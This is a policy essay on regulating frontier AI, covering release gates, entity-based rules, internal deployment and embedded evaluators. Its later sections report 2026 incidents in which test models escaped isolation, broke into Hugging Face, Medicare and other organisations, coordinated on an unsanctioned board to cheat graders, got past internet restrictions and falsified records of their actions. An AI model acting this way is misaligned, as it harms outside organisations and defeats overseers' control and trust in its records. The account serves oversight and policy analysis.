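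*AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by the same two authors, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the example to a whole attack. The attacker scans social media, picks a target, writes a personal message and uses stolen passwords to exploit the account. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself and that only the attacker's code combines them. This seems wrong about the last task, since using stolen passwords is malicious however the attacker obtained them. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider giving the model much more information about each user so that it could judge intent, but object that this would create a new store of personal data to steal.

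They would therefore put the main defences where attacks happen. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, they favour checks on people who buy materials or order synthetic DNA. They think regulators are right to focus more on the use of AI than on its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

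They argue that tests should find out what new things attackers can do with a model, so that defenders get early warning. They see no point in testing whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Outsiders should lead the testing, because a developer that builds the strongest possible attack with its own model may have to admit that it is selling something it cannot make safe.

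Companies that host models should also look for misuse after the fact. A single email about an overdue invoice is weak evidence of misuse, but three thousand from one account in a night, each addressed to a different company, are much stronger evidence, and a report of a fake login page may confirm it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children. These are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. They first also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew this exception because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think a developer may reasonably have a model refuse all requests for nude images, since users would lose far less than if it refused to write any emails.

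That correction gives a better test than the slogan. Building a refusal into the model makes sense when the harm is large and little legitimate use is lost, or when the developer can serve legitimate users another way. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra follow this logic, since most customers do not need advanced hacking and vetted defenders can still do it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the first essay, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

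The email example also fits current models less well. In 2024 an attacker usually had to combine the steps of an attack themselves. A model like Astra can carry out much of an attack itself, so the record of its task contains more of the context, and the developer's monitors can read that record. A careful attacker can still divide the work among several accounts or models, but when one agent is given the whole job, its record contains the evidence of intent.

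### Weights that nobody can recall

Governments can withdraw a hosted model after release. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US Commerce Department had ordered it under export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic objected that the jailbreak behind the order exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It said it supported a power to block unsafe releases but wanted it exercised through a fair and transparent process set out in statute (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*).

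An order to withdraw a model would not work on weights that people have already downloaded. This is a strong argument for testing open-weight models before publication, while their release can still be blocked. It also weakens rules that rely on the developer to monitor how people use its model.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, again by Kapoor and Narayanan, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so holding back one closed model delays access to its capabilities by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to license open models everywhere and control who may use the closed ones. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They point out that automated tools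 have for years found software flaws at a scale no person could match, and that these tools, which anyone could download, became a core part of defence.

They concede that restricting access may help for a short time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose open models catch up in six months. If defenders with early access can fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, an eighth will be left when attackers get the same tools. If halving the flaws takes six months, half will be left. A hospital with no security staff might fix none of them, and then the delay only postpones the damage.

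### Failures that appear in long use

Tests before release cover a tiny part of what a model will later do. Suppose a model deletes files it has no permission to touch in one task out of 100,000. A certifier who runs 5,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing this once or more. If customers run ten million tasks daily, it will happen about 100 times a day.

The length of each run matters as well as the number of runs. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding its authority in each hour of work, it will pass nearly every one-hour test, but it has a roughly 15 per cent chance of exceeding its authority at least once if it runs for a week. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

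Different tests of Astra gave conflicting impressions. OpenAI put decoy targets near difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned. But Mint reports that, in simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others depend on. Both results may be correct for their own set-ups, but a certifier who had run only OpenAI's test would have formed too favourable a view of Astra.

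Medicines raise the same problem, so regulators collect reports of side effects after approval. Anthropic's framework would similarly have developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days and update their risk assessments twice a year. OpenAI's monitors for Astra check the model's reasoning and actions while it works for customers. If the monitors stop a task in ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review it, while a task running through the API ends. OpenAI expects the monitors to interrupt some legitimate work.

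These measures are a good answer for hosted models, though they make release the start of supervision rather than a final check. They do little for open-weight models. They also depend on someone noticing when a customer gives an approved model new tools, which may increase the danger even though the model itself has not changed.

### Harm without a user

Rules on use can only work if somebody is using the model. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm either by following a malicious person's directions or by taking unauthorised actions on its own. The company notes that the second can happen during internal development as well as after release. No customer was directing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI had no customer account to close.

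Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the same defences work against misuse and misalignment. A well-secured server resists an intruder whether a criminal or a stray agent sent it. They also regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would stop using it long before it controlled anything important.

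AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, denying that control can make up for a lack of alignment or that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority. The events of 2026 support part of this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained by reinforcement learning towards a single goal to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were effective enough to break in. However, the damage was far from catastrophic, and better security at Hugging Face would have helped, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies.

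A legislator could also count the developer as a user of its own model. Rules on use would then cover the engineer who runs Heron on the company's cluster, and a certifier could require tests first. But this would move the required check from release to internal deployment. Amodei made a similar change in his November essay, which added checks before training and internal use that were not in his June essay.

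## The case for scrutinising the developer as a whole

Checks before training, internal use and release each need an event to trigger them. A company that improves a model a little every day may never have a distinct launch. The company is easier to identify than a launch, and it will probably still exist when its current models are obsolete.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, and that its duties should cover everything risky those companies do. Their sample text uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion. A developer falls under the law if it spent more than that on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open how heavy the duties should be. A company might only have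 to publish information, might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or might face constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

### Why research spending

Spending and training compute are both stand-ins for danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect spending to go out of date more slowly. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a bill that relied on training compute, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly under the bill's threshold. The list of companies with billion-dollar research budgets changes less often, and a legislator with no technical training can understand it.

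A law could instead impose duties when a developer finds that a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to deceive its testers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking. The public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about dangerous capabilities, so a law that added duties whenever a company found one could leave everyone less informed. A spending trigger would apply to a company regardless of what its tests found.

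They also list risks that no rule about models would address. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee. Two models may also be more dangerous together, for example if a capable agent lacks secret information about biological weapons but can query a weaker model that has it.

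Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. If a bank's procedures fail, a safe financial product can become risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve a drug as a product because carelessness at the company will not usually make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. The bank comparison suits hosted models, which the developer keeps running and changing, better than open-weight models, because nothing the developer does later will alter the files people have downloaded.

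Company-wide rules also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or running. It would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capability substantially. These requirements would apply whether the developer called the result a new model or an update.

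### One company under three kinds of law

Suppose Heron's developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has revenue of $2 billion. It sells Heron, uses a smaller unreleased model to write research code, and has a secret training method that would save a rival a lot of money. The table compares three simple laws.

| What happens | Law on models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Law on high-stakes uses | Law on developers spending over $1 billion |
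|---|---|---|---|
| A bank uses Heron to judge loan applications | Developer must test Heron | Bank must assess the risks | Developer must report Heron's risks, but the bank has no duty |
| Engineers let the smaller model start training runs | No duty | No duty, unless the law lists AI research as a use | Developer must assess and report the risks |
| The developer stores its secret method carelessly | No duty | No duty | Developer must protect it |
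| Managers abolish the safety committee | No duty | No duty | Developer must disclose the change |
| A start-up adapts a downloaded model to find software flaws | Depends on the model's compute | Start-up or its customers may have duties | No duty |

The last column assumes that legislators have written each of these duties well. A spending trigger only brings the company under the law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that it is not obvious how to regulate internal governance or the handling of secrets. But legislators cannot even try to regulate these through a law that covers only models.

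The law on uses is best suited to the bank, which knows its customers and decides what Heron may do. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about how widely such laws apply. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

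They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety often depends on the system around a model, but draw a different conclusion because they expect frontier developers to build and control the most widely used of these systems. That expectation holds for a chatbot or a coding agent that the developer runs, but much less for a system that a hospital builds on Heron.

### Models that never leave the company

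Customers, outside researchers and journalists scrutinise a model that is on sale, but not one that only employees use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal model may also have fewer safeguards. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems edit code or launch training runs. The two main worries in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer from Apollo Research, are that a misaligned model might gain influence over AI research and that a few people in a company might gather enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

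Kwon and Casper looked for these risks in four sets of rules: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill from September 2025. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing systems, and regulators who lack information.

The EU Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". One of its recitals treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think most internal research agents would fall under the Act because they need tools and connections to company systems. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they don't think this should protect a company that uses AI to speed up commercial development. The limits of the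 Act's coverage and of this exemption remain untested.

The California and New York laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report on each new model does not apply to internal use. But both laws also require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". If 40 engineers used Heron's successor for two weeks, the developer could argue that this was or was not extensive use.

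AIREA would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would apply only when the model left the developer's custody. A company could run the same model internally for years without facing the ban.

The second gap is that small changes can add up between reports. California and New York require a summary of internal-use risks every quarter, while the EU code calls for an updated report after a material change, such as access to more tools. In all three places, the developer has a large say in which changes matter. If engineers improve an internal agent's success on some measure by 3 per cent each working day, nobody would call any one of those changes material, but after 20 of them the agent would be about 80 per cent better on that measure.

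Regulators may also not know that a model exists. Under AIREA they could demand its weights, but only if they knew whom to ask. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register with a state office and renew every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally. The EU requires detailed model reports when a model goes on the market, so for an internal model, officials would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. California and New York receive summaries and cannot independently check them.

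Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. A limit on total inference compute would be easier to verify but might not match the risk. These triggers are tied to systems, but a regulator can apply them only by looking across the company. The paper therefore supports examining the whole company more than it supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, though that test would at least give the regulator a list of companies to ask.

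### Company-wide duties in state law

By August 2026, three states had passed frontier safety laws, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). These laws place many of their duties on companies.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, review it annually and publish any material change within 30 days. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue limit and similar duties but generally allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

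California also protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report concerns, and requires an anonymous internal channel for those reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found such protections in most of the frameworks it examined, but not in RAISE. The omission matters for internal deployment because an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company's quarterly summary is false. Illinois's SB 315 adds a different check by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

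Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a yearly minimum of either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Both this test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover Heron's developer. SB 53's duties for large developers would not apply unless the company had trained a larger model, because Heron used only about a quarter of the required compute. A test based on revenue alone would also miss a well-funded company that sold nothing and kept its best model for its own use, which is a problem for a law concerned with internal deployment. Anthropic's test would cover such a company through its research spending.

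Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that combining a model trigger with duties on the company could be a sensible intermediate step. But broad duties can still be weak. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, published before the December bills, ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A developer could therefore comply by accurately describing a poor procedure and following it. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

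### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who has almost as much access inside a developer as an employee has. They can follow work from one model to the next and ask an engineer about it the same day, which a quarterly summary does not allow.

Amodei promised in September 2026 that external evaluators at Anthropic would be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication to protect their trade secrets, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full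 text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators should have the expertise to recognise misleading test results and should not own shares in the company they assess.

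Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions publicly, without revealing the redacted material.

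METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three access levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. OpenAI signed its own agreements with four assessors in November.

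METR had already been moving towards this kind of work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out plans for regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than model by model. By October 2026 METR had completed several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and on 5 November it published two more assessments of the company. These do not come from the embedded scheme, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Work on them began earlier and drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews.

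The results still show what a reviewer can learn from access to a whole company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also judged that the public version of the risk report understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains, so a tester with only Anthropic's public products would have had little chance of detecting the speed-up.

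Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for keeping some details secret. Still, the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, although METR was at least free to describe in general terms what was missing.

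### Small firms, suppliers and partners

A spending test will miss some dangerous work. A start-up with $5 million could download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on hacking tasks and release the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They expect that rules on frontier companies would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would bring new risks, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Testing large developers' models before the weights are published would also limit the dangerous capabilities available for small firms to build on, at least when the original developer is within the regulator's reach.

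Owners can deliberately blur the boundary of a company. Two businesses with the same owner might each spend $900 million on one project and claim to be under the $1 billion limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

Independent suppliers are harder to cover. The firm that sells RL environments to Heron's developer may have 30 employees and a different owner, yet its graders shape Heron's behaviour. The developer could remain responsible for whatever it buys, and its contracts could require suppliers to give reviewers access to their code and staff. That works while the supplier needs the developer's business, but a cloud provider larger than the developer might refuse, so the law would have to give reviewers access directly.

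### Harmless projects in large companies

If a law covers the whole of a company that spends billions on AI, a small weather-forecasting team there could have to fill in forms about biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text limits this problem by counting only research aimed at models with broad, roughly human-level abilities, so a company that made only film recommenders would not be covered.

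Once a company is covered, its duties should still depend on the activity. The weather team might confirm once a year that its model is narrow and has no access to the frontier cluster, while the team running autonomous research agents would face detailed review. Somebody has to verify the weather team's description, but that should take little work.

Larger developers can also afford compliance more easily. A compliance team costing $20 million a year would take less than 1 per cent of the research budget at Heron's developer, but two thirds of the budget at a start-up with $30 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten, few enough for a regulator with scarce technical staff to know each one well.

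### Whom the evaluators depend on

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but KSL reports that METR receives access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. An evaluator that offended a developer could lose its access and tokens.

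There is evidence that such concerns affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had not removed anything important to their conclusions. But according to The Indian Express, they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

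METR's November findings are evidence on the other side, because METR published an unwelcome judgement about Anthropic's risk report in the month the company planned to go public. The right to dispute redactions also makes it harder for a company to hide a finding. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for further protections, including broad access, independent control of findings and safeguards against retaliation.

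Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. A law could remove much of this dependence on the developer's consent by guaranteeing access and letting an agency assign evaluators. The US executive branch is considering another option, a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. Its rules would have the force of law, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court, according to Lawfare. Critics fear that the industry would capture it, so how its leaders are chosen would matter as much as its powers.

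Two honest evaluators with secure access to the same internal records could still interpret them differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" may be premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants companies to make the evidence about risk transparent, so that standards do not have to rest on private judgement.

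## Whether serious harm can occur before release

Safety scrutiny at release comes early enough only if a model can't do harm before then, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. In 2026, models under test broke into other organisations' computers several times, which leaves little doubt that some harm can occur before release.

Whether the harm was serious depends on the standard. Breaking into a company's systems is a crime when a person does it. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the 2026 incidents all fell far short of the damage or injury that would let a court halt a model under Anthropic's draft bill.

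### The 2026 incidents by stage

| Stage | Date | Model | Affected | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 September | An internal OpenAI research model | A public chatbot service | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes |
| Evaluation | From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic research model | Three organisations | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case |
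| Evaluation | 18 June | An unreleased OpenAI model | Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system | OpenAI, in August, at least six weeks later |
| Evaluation | 8 to 19 July | An internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, account holders at four other services, OpenAI itself | Hugging Face, within about two days of the agents entering its production systems; OpenAI, after eight days |
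| Internal use and evaluation | Before 20 July | A long-running OpenAI model | A public software project | OpenAI, during monitored use; it gives no interval |

The Hugging Face intrusion did the most damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to a research model that the company never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used other people's accounts on four other services.

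Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most had received test tasks that were impossible to solve, and they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

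Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems, according to a timeline relayed by the blogger Philipp Dubach. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In training runs in May, agents had begun to leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the cyber tests, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The intrusion happened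 during evaluation, but the behaviour that led to it had appeared in training two months earlier.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

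In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

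Accounts differ slightly on the stage at which the Medicare case occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the breaches of Australian government websites occurred while it was evaluating a model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes the opening statement of the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who referred more broadly to "internal training and evaluation". Evaluation is therefore the best label for the Medicare case. Some of the other Australian cases may belong to training, but all the cases came before release.

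The model reached non-public Medicare statistics but no personal health records. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The table therefore lists the cases that companies have found and described, and it probably leaves out many smaller ones.

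The September incident did almost no harm. The model was supposed to work without live internet access, but it got past the restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports.

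The long-running model is the table's only case from ordinary work inside a company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use revealed failures the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, added safeguards and then restored access. In the best-documented failure, which happened during an evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat but also submitted them to a public software project. The harm was slight because the results were useful and other participants built on them, but a model that had found something dangerous could have published it in the same way.

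### Tests as a source of harm

Most of these incidents happened during evaluation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a release gate. To decide whether a model is safe to release, testers have to find out the worst it can do, so they switch off some safeguards and have it attempt realistic attacks. The Hugging Face intrusion arose from this kind of test.

Government testers have had the same trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios adds that Meta has reported a similar escape in its internal testing. In its account of the institute's tests, OpenAI says the testers gave the agents live internet access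 without specifying exactly how the agents could use it. A law that requires more tests before release could therefore increase the danger during testing, unless it also sets standards for how testers contain the model.

Approval for release also doesn't establish how a model will behave in later tests. Customers can buy GPT-5.6 with its normal safeguards, but the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the July tests ran without some of them. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, attacks on infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. The version that a certifier approves for sale may be much safer than the one the developer's staff test.

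### Harm that needs a release

Some harm requires release because it starts with an outsider who has access to a model and intends to misuse it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude model against other organisations. The attackers needed access to Claude, so a safety check before release or better checks on customers could have stopped or hindered them. Phishing and help with biological weapons also mostly depend on malicious outsiders having access.

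Release also multiplies the number of tasks. Suppose Heron attacks outside systems in one out of 10,000 test tasks with its safeguards off, and in one out of a million customer tasks with them on. A test campaign of 200,000 tasks would produce about 20 attacks. Ten million customer tasks a day would produce about that many every two days. Customers who deliberately use Heron to attack someone would add to that number.

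This gives supporters of release gates a good reason to keep them. But before release, a victim may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face, for example, spent several days investigating an attacker it could not identify. The model may also be more capable than any on the market, in which case the people defending against it will have had no chance to prepare.

### Three routes to harm before release

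A model can cause harm before release through its own actions, through the theft of its weights, or by passing on a fault to later models. The 2026 incidents are good evidence for the first and much weaker evidence for the other two.

The models' actions caused all the harm in the table, and nobody directed the models to attack the real organisations they harmed. The incidents show that a model can get into well-known companies and government websites while its developer believes it is confined to a test. The damage stayed limited and the models were pursuing narrow goals, such as a better test score, so the incidents do not show that a model can cause a catastrophe this way.

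Weights can also be stolen before release, since they exist as soon as a model is trained. Neither OpenAI's summary of the July incident nor Anthropic's review describes any stolen weights, and Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself out. The concern therefore still rests mainly on the argument that weights are valuable and a company's security may not keep out a determined state. The July incident gives this argument some support, because agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and made changes that may have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. A human thief could use an opening like that even if the model never touched its own weights.

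Theft would also bypass a release gate. If someone stole Heron's weights a week after pre-training, they could fine-tune the model for hacking while the developer was still preparing its tests. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, theft remains a danger after launch, so the best protection is security throughout the model's life.

The third route is for one model to pass a fault to the next through the outputs, scores and code it supplies. OpenAI was concerned enough about this to stop training and running models derived from the one behind the July attack. Its investigation found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model. It also found that training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the cyber tests. These findings show how a fault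 can grow during one model's training, but not that a later model inherited it.

There is some direct evidence that models influence one another, but none that they inherit one another's faults. After OpenAI's long-running model posted its results in public, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found them during a test by another company, used them and credited the source. In July, a separate internal OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left on the company's systems. Both models picked up the material while doing a task, and no training was involved. Harm could plausibly pass through training data, but none of these incidents is a confirmed case of it.

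### Better isolation or a more dangerous technology

One interpretation of the 2026 incidents is that companies made ordinary security mistakes that better isolation will fix. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Somebody left a connection open, nobody checked it, and the models used basic techniques against poorly protected targets. Kwon likewise described the Australian breaches as not very sophisticated. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune in August 2026 that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

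OpenAI's mistakes fit this reading too. It had systems that monitored models' reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. Some of the other faults were easy to fix. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding a model for reporting them, would take away much of the reason to cheat.

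On the other reading, models have become capable enough to make development itself hazardous. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it says that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

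Comparing older and newer models supports this view. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The long-running model spent an hour looking for a way to submit its results, and found one. In the July tests, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but agents soon found others by using flaws unknown to the software's makers. A company can make the same security mistake for years without consequence if its software never searches for ways around restrictions.

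Wijk and colleagues report two further problems that better isolation alone might not solve. Working as a group, agents achieved things that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have achieved alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. At least a fifth of the agents studied also showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. This is still a minor problem, but monitoring depends on accurate records, and a more capable model might falsify them more thoroughly.

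Neither reading explains every incident. The security account fits Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare case well, because a properly closed network would probably have prevented most of the harm. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to blame on carelessness. OpenAI was careless about the warnings, but the models escaped from an isolated environment that it had built and tested.

Anthropic's incidents also give reason to doubt that more capable models necessarily behave worse. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, carried on after recognising that it had reached real systems. The newest stopped, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one. Better training may therefore make models more restrained as they become more capable, but Anthropic acknowledges that three cases with different tasks cannot establish a trend.

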